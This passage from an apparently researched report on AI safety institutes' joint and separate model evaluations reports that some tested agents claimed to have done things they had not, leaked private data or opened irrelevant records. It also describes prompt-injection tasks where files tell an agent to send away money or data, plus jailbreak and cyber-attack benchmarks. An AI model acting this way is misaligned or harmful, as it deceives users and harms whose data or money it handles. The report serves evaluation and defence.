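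These similarities make American pressure a poor explanation for the European list of risks, since China produced much the same list without it. But the two lists are not necessarily independent. The EU had published drafts of its code from November 2024, and Chinese researchers could read both those drafts and the American companies' policies. China and India had also signed the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, which named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns and mentioned problems of control.

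The international scientific report that Japan AISI cites is another shared source. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report and later led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code. Experts nominated by China and India sat on the report's advisory panel. Researchers and officials in all these countries have therefore read some of the same documents, and a few people helped write more than one of them.

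China is more distinctive in the rules its companies must follow. In February 2024, a government standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services that list 31 risks, starting with threats to the political system. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it should answer. Litmus in Singapore also has a default mark of 95 per cent, but it applies to a different test.

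India published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines call for an assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India, and list malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, loss of control and threats to national security among the risks. The list overlaps with the allies' on cyberattacks and loss of control, but gives more attention to deepfakes and harm to vulnerable groups. India has not published thresholds for dangerous capabilities like those of the Shanghai laboratory. It decided against a new AI law for now and set up its AI safety institute as a network of universities and other partners.

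## What the joint tests found, and whose tools they used

Guides and laws set out what governments want developers to test. A joint test also needs tasks, software and scoring rules, which the participants must write or choose from what others have published. The Network's members have run three joint tests, and Singapore and South Korea ran a fourth as a pair.

| Test | Leaders | Models tested | Software |
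|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Inspect and Moonshot |
| Languages and cyber tasks, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Moonshot for languages, Inspect for cyber tasks |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Two unnamed models in each half | Moonshot for fraud and leaks, Inspect for cyber tasks |
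| Data leaks, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three agents | Two separately built set-ups |

In the three Network tests, the members cared more about comparing methods than about the scores.

### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, just before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They used three public benchmarks, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading, and some of its questions have no answer in the text. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. All three came from American researchers at OpenAI and Stanford University.

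The best models already scored close to the maximum on the first two, so the teams didn't expect to learn much about Llama. They wanted to see whether three institutes would get the same result, and at first the results differed. On GSM8K, Singapore reported 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, although Singapore and the United States had given the model the same eight worked examples.

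The teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each institute's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Singapore moved towards the other two, but this looks like learning rather than deference, because the teams had found a specific cause that anyone could check.

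The SQuAD2.0 results still differed, at 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If a model gives the correct three-word answer within a six-word reply, its precision is 50 per cent, its recall 100 per cent and its F1 score 67 per cent. Telling the model to answer briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its understanding of the text. The Americans had spent longer on their prompt, gave more prescriptive instructions and had the model reason step by step.

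None of the three teams persuaded the others to adopt its prompt. They discussed the trade-offs and reported the range of results, which gave them more information about the model than any one score.

Only the Americans ran MMMLU. Llama scored highest in English and far lower in Yoruba and Swahili. After discussing this, the members concluded that native speakers might help make such tests fairer, and native speakers had a large role in the second exercise.

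### Languages and cyber tasks

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. They published a summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the half about languages.

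Singapore's institute used its Moonshot software to test two open models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A judge model marked the answers, and then people at each institute marked those in the languages they knew.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The models were worst at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules, and best at refusing to help with violations of intellectual property. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned against a harmful request and then partly answered it.

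*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge model disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of answers) and Telugu (15 per cent). Models have far more Japanese text to learn from than Telugu, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain the judge's mistakes.

Most of the 699 prompts in the full set came from American organisations, with 400 from MLCommons, the consortium whose benchmark Singapore also recommends to companies, and 251 from Meta. Japan's National Institute of Informatics wrote the other 48, or 7 per cent. The institutes therefore tested Farsi and Korean mainly with translations of English prompts, some of which still contained English names. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough and that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture.

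In the cyber half, Britain used Inspect to run Mistral Large on two benchmarks. Cybench, from researchers at Stanford, has 40 professional-level hacking challenges. The French institute supplied the other, an internal benchmark with 13,000 prompts. Britain ran each task ten times, with Cybench in both English and Korean, for a total of 800 runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The summary gives no scores for either.

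The members reported that agreeing on prompts before they started saved them time compared with the pilot. The Paris version of the summary adds that they used Inspect to do this. A version dated 10 February mentions the same saving but doesn't credit Inspect, so it is unclear how much the software helped.

### The American absence

The United States helped lead the pilot, but it does not appear in Vij and colleagues' list of participants. It was still involved, since the February summary credits it with input and analysis on the cyber tasks. It is not on the list for the third exercise.

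Neither the members' reports nor the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) gives a reason for this, and nor do Adan and colleagues, who recorded every institute's role in the three exercises. The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible reason, but the American role may have shrunk earlier. Yoo's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* (2025) reported the day after the inauguration that four institutes had been testing the Google and Mistral models. The head of the Korean institute listed them as those of Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. But the list also left out Australia, Canada, France and Kenya, which all took part, so the omission of the United States may mean little.

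Official accounts of the exercises also differ on who took part and who led. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but the reports themselves list nine participants. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a third leader of the test on agents, but the participants' report names only Singapore and Britain.

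### Agents: fraud and leaks

In July 2025, the members published first results from the third exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail. Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

The institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as a fake email account or bank, to carry out three kinds of task:

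- In a harmful task, the user asked for something wrong, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused.
- In a task with a hidden instruction, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page told the agent to send away money or private data. The agent passed if it did the harmless part and ignored the rest.
- In a risky task, the request was harmless but easy to mishandle. For example, the agent had to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. It passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

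Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. Model B averaged about 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35 per cent. Chat models in the second exercise had done much better, but the two exercises used different models, tasks and risks.

An agent could also fail a task by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work its tools, so a pass rate of 46 per cent does not mean that a model acted dangerously in the other 54 per cent of tasks. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were less able to follow them. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

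Two judge models and people marked the agents' actions. Judge C disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Judge D on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, when one agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

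The judges could also be far too strict. In the Japanese team's figures for 25 English tasks with hidden instructions to leak data, people passed Model A on 21 (84 per cent), while one judge model passed it on only 7 (28 per cent). An institute that relied on this judge alone would have reached the opposite conclusion about Model A.

The sample was small, and the institutes ran each model only once in each language. A pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The Canadian team reports Model A's overall result in English as 57.1 per cent, the Korean team as 59.5 and the French team as 60. These differences may come from how each team treated tasks that nobody could classify.

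The members also did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or compare its results with other evaluations of the same models. Both models are now more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

### Who wrote the fraud and leakage tasks

Seah and colleagues list the datasets the institutes took their tasks from. The table adds the main institutions of the people who wrote those datasets.

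| Dataset | Authors' institutions | Fraud tasks | Leakage tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Gray Swan AI (US), UK AISI | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Tsinghua University (China) | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| InjecAgent | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (US) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| ToolEmu | University of Toronto and Vector Institute (Canada), Stanford University (US) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
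| BrowserART | Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan AI (US) | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs (Switzerland) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| New Kenyan tasks | Kenya's institute | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety, University of Illinois and others (US) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 79 | 79 | 158 |

The rows add up to 158 tasks, but Seah and colleagues report 156. The difference arises because the Kenyan team counted 77 fraud tasks instead of 79. Its count of 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions matches AgentDojo, so the two missing tasks probably came from one of the other fraud datasets.

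American companies, universities or non-profits helped write 104 of the 158 tasks, about two-thirds. The American government wrote none of them. The only government institutes that helped write any were Kenya's and UK AISI, which contributed through AgentHarm.

A fifth of the tasks came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, although most of the participating governments are American allies. This suggests that the institutes did not choose datasets by political loyalty. They had few datasets to choose from, because researchers had published little on the safety of agents. The institutes had to rewrite some tasks from benchmarks for chat models, for example by changing "write instructions to do x" to "do x".

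The source of a task could greatly affect the result. Judging by the numbers, all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions came from AgentDojo, and all 25 such leakage tasks came from InjecAgent. In English, Model A passed 31 per cent of these fraud tasks and 84 per cent of these leakage tasks. It may be better at protecting data than money, but the two benchmarks also hide their instructions in different ways, so the test can't separate the model's behaviour from the benchmarks' design.

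### Agents: cyber tasks

Britain led the cyber half. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two more unnamed models, E and F, and the institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. The tests used Cybench again and added Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks from researchers at Princeton University. In both benchmarks, the model has to find a "flag", a secret string of text, by breaking into a system or decoding a file.

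The institutes started from the same settings. Each model had ten attempts at every task, could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and could run commands and Python programs. The institutes then varied, one at a time, the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

They analysed the results with HiBayES, statistical software from UK AISI. With ten attempts at each of 79 tasks, a model produces 790 results on Intercode. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, but a simple analysis would treat all 790 results as independent. HiBayES instead groups attempts by task and tasks by benchmark, then estimates how much each setting changes the chance of success, with a margin of error.

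The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5 and 8.2 per cent, respectively.

The settings made much less difference. The largest drop from a new prompt was about 6 percentage points. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. When the institutes took away the Python tool, the models usually ran Python through the command line instead. Only temperature had a clear effect, and only on one model, which did worse at higher temperatures. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis but as Model F in their closing advice. Model F is probably a slip, because in a separate analysis of Intercode, Model E's average score also fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures.

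Suppose a government required stronger safeguards for any model that solved more than half of a cyber benchmark. Both models would need them if the government used Intercode, but neither would if it used Cybench. None of the prompts the institutes tried would have changed this, although the highest temperature might have brought Model E below the threshold on Intercode.

In this test, then, the benchmark's suppliers influenced the result more than the people who set the procedure. An ally that uses another country's benchmark but chooses its own settings controls only the less influential of the two decisions. University researchers, not governments, supplied the benchmark here, so the institutes were drawing on a common source.

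This conclusion has limits. A large gap was predictable, because Cybench's challenges are for professionals, while many of Intercode's come from picoCTF, a competition for students. The institutes also tried only mild changes and never varied the scoring rule in their main analysis. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so an institute that counted a task as solved after a single success would credit the model with all 45.

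Procedure also matters more when evaluators compare models than when they judge one model alone. Model E led Model F by 11 points on Intercode. In the pilot, different prompts had changed a single model's score by more than 9 points. If two institutes each tested one of these models, using different prompts, they could hide most of that lead or nearly double it.

### Borrowed code and borrowed mistakes

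The United States took no part in the third exercise, but the exercise used American code. In a footnote, Seah and colleagues credit CAISI for the version of Cybench they ran and for the agents, or scaffolding, that came with it.

The software was a derived standard, but the benchmark was not necessarily one. Cybench came from researchers at Stanford, and Britain had already used it in the second exercise, so the members did not need CAISI to tell them about it. They did, however, adopt American decisions about how to set up each task and how the agent should work, some of which may have affected the scores. With the standard prompt, for example, Model F ended about 40 per cent of its failed attempts early by using a tool called "give_up". If that tool came with CAISI's agents, a model's score depended partly on an American decision to let it quit.

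The institutes borrowed from each other. They ran the cyber tests in Inspect, a British tool, which suggests that CAISI had written its code to work with it.

They also inherited mistakes from the benchmarks. One Intercode task tells the model to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file's real name is "encrypt.py". This caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

Other failures came from the test environment. An automated search of the transcripts found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks. In one task, the model could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed cases and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues think that a more capable model could have worked around most of these faults, but that the scores may still be too low.

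The members found these faults in the borrowed benchmark because they read the transcripts. They recommended that evaluators check that every task is solvable and consider leaving out those that are not.

### What France, South Korea and Kenya did differently

Three institutes departed from Singapore's plan for the fraud and leakage test.

France changed the instructions for the judge model. Singapore had asked the judge to classify the task and then decide whether the agent had passed. The French team pointed out that the evaluators already knew the type of task, so asking the judge could only introduce errors. The team removed that question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed.

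The extra question helps distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one. Suppose two agents each fail to refuse 40 harmful tasks. One completes 35 of them and the other only 5, because its tools keep breaking. Both have the same pass rate, but the first is much more dangerous. France tried its version on a model it ran on its own computers.

South Korea tested whether Singapore's settings mattered by running Model A at 11 temperatures, five times each, and found no significant difference in safety. It also tested six other models of different sizes. Larger models usually passed more often, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The Korean team suspected that the judge models might have marked some answers wrongly. This is plausible because the team used the same two judge models, and both had given different marks from people on so many tasks.

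Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks about phishing and impersonation, with their own tools. Some mentioned Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and its payment service M-Pesa. When Singapore's team translated the tasks into Hindi, it replaced these names with Airtel and Airtel Money, which Indian users would know. Kenya was the only participant to write a new set of tasks for the test. Adan and colleagues also credit France with new tasks, but France's contribution came from AgentDojo, which already existed.

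France's change is the best evidence of independent judgement, because the team examined a shared method, found a fault and explained its alternative. But the members did not use the French version for the main results. South Korea usefully checked the procedure but kept the tasks and the judges, so it could not have discovered that the tasks themselves were misleading.

Kenya had more influence over what the test covered, but its ten tasks made up only about 6 per cent of the total and could change an agent's overall pass rate by only 6 points. Singapore ran those tasks on Moonshot and scored them by its own rules.

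Canada's team also describes running Granite Guardian, a small safety filter from IBM, on the Farsi prompts, although Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The filter flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5 per cent of the leakage prompts as harmful. The second figure would fit 28 of the 29 leakage tasks in which the user asked for something harmful.

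The participants followed Singapore's methods but also helped change them. After the second exercise, they reported that seeing the judge model's marks might influence people. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the marks on a separate sheet and also used two judge models instead of one.

### Who uses the shared software

The joint tests are good evidence that several institutes can use Inspect. In the second exercise, members used it to read transcripts from the British tests. In the third, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran their own cyber tests with it.

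There is less evidence that other institutes used Moonshot. Singapore used it to run the main language tests and the fraud and leakage tests, then sent the other institutes the results and a guide to marking them, so they did not need to run Moonshot themselves. Japan and Australia repeated some of the language tests separately and may have used Moonshot to do so.

The members used HiBayES in the cyber half of the third exercise, which Britain led. That alone does not show that any other institute has adopted HiBayES for its own work.

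Adan and colleagues point out that the leaders of each exercise ran the main tests themselves. The leaders mostly used their own software, and because Britain and Singapore led in all three exercises, their tools appear in all three. Other institutes may have used Inspect or Moonshot only because the leader did. This kind of influence comes from coordination and doesn't necessarily reflect a lasting preference. Japan, for example, co-led the language tests that ran on Moonshot but still built its own evaluation software.

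### Singapore and South Korea on their own

The third exercise showed that agents often mishandled private data even when nobody was trying to trick them. Singapore and South Korea investigated this further without the rest of the Network. They published the results in June 2026, and Baek, Noh and colleagues describe them in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

The two institutes designed 12 ordinary office and household tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day, handling a refund and booking a flight. In one, an agent has to pass on an outgoing employee's work files without including private information. The institutes looked for five kinds of mistake:

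- failing to recognise sensitive data, such as a password
- sending information to the wrong people
- breaking a company's rules on data
- collecting or sharing more than the task needs
- opening records that have nothing to do with the task

They agreed on the main features of the agents and on the scoring criteria, but each built its own software and test environment. They wanted to find out whether the differences would affect the results. In South Korea's version, for example, the agent used a tool to ask a simulated user questions, while in Singapore's, the software passed messages between the agent and the user.

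This design is closer to an independent check than anything in the Network's exercises, because an error in one institute's code would probably make the two sets of results differ. It does not check the tasks and criteria, because the institutes wrote those together.

They also tried to make marking less vague. For each task, they gave a judge model between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a particular kind of password, rather than asking it whether the agent had behaved safely. The judge read the whole record of the agent's actions, so it could catch a leak that the agent's final answer did not mention.

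Safety and competence had separate scores. If an agent never sent an email, the judge marked any question about the email's contents as not applicable. An agent could break down before six of a task's ten safety questions applied, pass the other four, and score 100 per cent for safety, even though the test had shown very little. Singapore and South Korea therefore also reported how often questions did not apply.

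None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents that finished a task had often opened data they did not need or sent it to the wrong people. Some also claimed to have done things they had not.

The United States and Britain had no part in designing this test, and its questions came from what Singapore and South Korea had seen themselves. Both institutes still used some American technology, connecting their agents to email, calendars and databases through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced and other developers have since adopted.

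## What separate tests of the same models show

Institutes that test the same model separately can each choose their own tasks, without having to agree on them as they would for a joint test. Their choices show what each government worries about. If two different sets of tasks lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion deserves more trust than the result of a shared test.

The American and British institutes have the fullest public record of separate tests of the same models. Both can build their own tests, so their record is weak evidence of what a smaller ally would do.

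### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK AI safety institutes first published results for the same model in November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, calls the work a joint evaluation, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests". Between them they examined biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, but they published only the American results on biology.

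The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the instructions that the American institute gave the judge model that graded its safeguard tests. If an ally reused those instructions, outsiders could recognise the wording.

OpenAI's o1 came next, in December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes that work, and their full report covers biology, cyber, and software and AI development. Unlike the previous evaluation, it does not cover safeguards. UK AISI tested software skills by running o1 as an agent and reported its own method and results.

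The two governments agreed on which risks to test but kept their own benchmarks and procedures. Their agreement on risks is weak evidence that either copied the other, because the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI already covered similar risks.

The institutes can't compare raw scores from separate tests, because one set of tasks may be much easier than the other. Intercode, for example, was much easier than Cybench. They can instead test older models on the same tasks as the new model and see which of them it performs like.

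Anthropic later let both institutes attack the same safeguard, a filter called Constitutional Classifiers that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after the models' release.

### How CAISI tests Chinese models

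An institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model like o1 before release. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so any institute with enough computing power can download and test them without permission.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

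The gaps in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. CAISI also counted downloads, because the plan included assessing how widely people were using foreign AI. The commerce secretary said the results showed that "American AI dominates".

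In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi beat gpt-oss, another open-weight model, on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5 to 42.2 per cent), but trailed it on another, Cybench (40.0 to 49.5 per cent). If an institute had used only one of these benchmarks, its choice would have determined which model it judged better at hacking.

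By May 2026 CAISI was also estimating how many months Chinese models were behind. It adapted a method from school testing called item response theory, which gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

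In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. Both findings could be right for the benchmarks used. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6, scoring 90 per cent to Opus's 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

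V4 Pro may have seen some public questions in training, or the public tests may be too easy to separate the models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have looked at the scores and then picked the benchmarks that made DeepSeek look worst. It could still have committed to a set that favoured American models.

CAISI's next major report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, was more favourable to a Chinese developer. In CAISI's tests, no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was acting as an agent. The model also resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, although it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. An institute that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish the good results.

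### The measure of party narratives

The AI Action Plan also called for tests of whether Chinese models follow state narratives, according to SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI asked models politically sensitive questions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers that echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models.

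A ratio of four could mean rates of 4 and 1 per cent, or 80 and 20 per cent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for one dataset, in which V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers, more than twice the 5 per cent in English.

CAISI expanded the set of questions for its Kimi evaluation and reported a "CCP alignment score". This is the percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with on each question, averaged over all the questions. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not directly comparable with the September ones because the questions had changed.

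CAISI treats a high score as a sign of censorship, but repeating talking points is different from being censored. A model that refuses to discuss a subject is censored even though it repeats none. The score also depends on which talking points the evaluators put on the list.

This American test is distinctive, so an ally that used the same questions and talking points would almost certainly have taken them from CAISI. Just asking DeepSeek about Taiwan would be much weaker evidence of borrowing, since any government worried about Chinese influence could think of that.

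UK AISI's 2026 comparison of Chinese models covered only cyber, so its omission of political narratives is weak evidence that Britain adopts American practice selectively. CAISI's own reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also leave out the political narratives score.

The British choice also doesn't show what Japan, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan or European countries have done. Taiwan, for example, would have its own reasons to want a talking-points test. The dates of any allied test would help show whether the ally was following CAISI. An ally would look like a follower if it introduced a talking-points score soon after CAISI did, then dropped it when CAISI stopped reporting one.

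American interest in the subject may revive. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Its recommendations include working with allies. If the US government asked allied institutes to test for political narratives, they might adopt the test under pressure even if they doubted its value.

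### How far behind, according to Britain

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail closed models by four to seven months, based on the institute's own cyber tasks.

The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from problems for people with no security training to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also had models try to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

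| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Chinese and American models | Open-weight and closed models |
| Subjects | Cyber, software, science, mathematics and others | Cyber |
| Tests | Public benchmarks and some of its own | Its own short tasks and cyber ranges |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall: like GPT-5, about 8 months older | Short tasks: like Opus 4.5, 5 months older. Range: below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
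| GLM-5.2 | Overall: like GPT-5.2, about 6 months older. Cyber: like Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Short tasks: like Opus 4.6, 4 months older. Range: like Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |

CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using different tests. CAISI used hacking competitions and a benchmark on flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, while UK AISI used its own short tasks. This is some of the best evidence that an American and a British result support each other, because an error in either set of tasks would probably have produced a different match.

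The larger difference over DeepSeek V4 Pro arises partly because the two institutes tested different ranges of fields. CAISI averaged its results across five equally weighted fields, while UK AISI tested only one. A model that is five months behind in hacking and further behind in abstract reasoning could easily be eight months behind overall.

Results also depend on the type of task. V4 Pro was only five months behind on short tasks, but on the British range it did worse than a model released seven months earlier. A model can be good at each skill and still fail to sustain a long attack. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

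Months are also a rough measure of the lag. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If a Chinese model's score falls between theirs, the choice of which one to match it to changes the estimated lag by about three months. The lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber, but it scored 21 per cent on the browser benchmark, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April.

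The institutes also described the trend differently. UK AISI found that the cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, had since narrowed. CAISI wrote in May 2026 that the leading American models tend to be about eight months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. Both could be right, because CAISI covered several subjects together and fitted straight lines to scores since late 2024, which can hide a recent change.

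UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, "according to external data". The institute later ran its own cyber tests and found a longer gap for 2025, which suggests that it was willing to publish a result that differed from the external estimate it had relied on.

### Baselines and purposes

CAISI and UK AISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of different models and got very different results. UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, which performed similarly on the short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars per task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents, or about one forty-fifth as much. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

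Each institute counted only tasks that both models in its comparison had solved, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of baseline. CAISI excluded American models that cost much more per token than V4 Pro, which makes sense for a buyer who wants a comparable American product at a similar price. The British comparison shows how much cheaper a given level of hacking skill has become, which matters more to someone defending a network.

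The institutes also group the models differently. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones because Congress and the White House worry about dependence on a rival. UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, whichever country it comes from. If OpenAI released an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones, the gap that UK AISI measures would disappear, but the American lead over China that CAISI measures would stay the same.

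Their procedures differ in smaller ways, such as how they limit tokens. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens on its hacking tasks, so the two limits can't be compared directly. The weighted total is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 23 per cent of the new tokens it reads, plus 2 per cent of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 400,000 were new, would use 692,000 weighted tokens.

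UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2. The model's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

CAISI ran many of these tests on Inspect, which is British software. It tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with agents that came with Inspect, and it rewrote the browser benchmark to run in Inspect. It also used an existing Inspect version of an OpenAI science benchmark. The United States was adopting an ally's software while choosing its own tasks and baselines.

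### Kimi K3

The two institutes combined their methods for Moonshot's next major model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before anyone could download it. The institutes used ExploitBench, the browser benchmark from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, and "The Last Ones", the British range. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University, so UK AISI was not adopting a test written by the American government. But CAISI jointly published results from a test that UK AISI had already been using.

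In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the browser software with a known flaw and tries to build an attack. The highest level of success is running any code the attacker wants. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. On the range, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

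Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The result still shows that Chinese models had become capable of an attack of this kind, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

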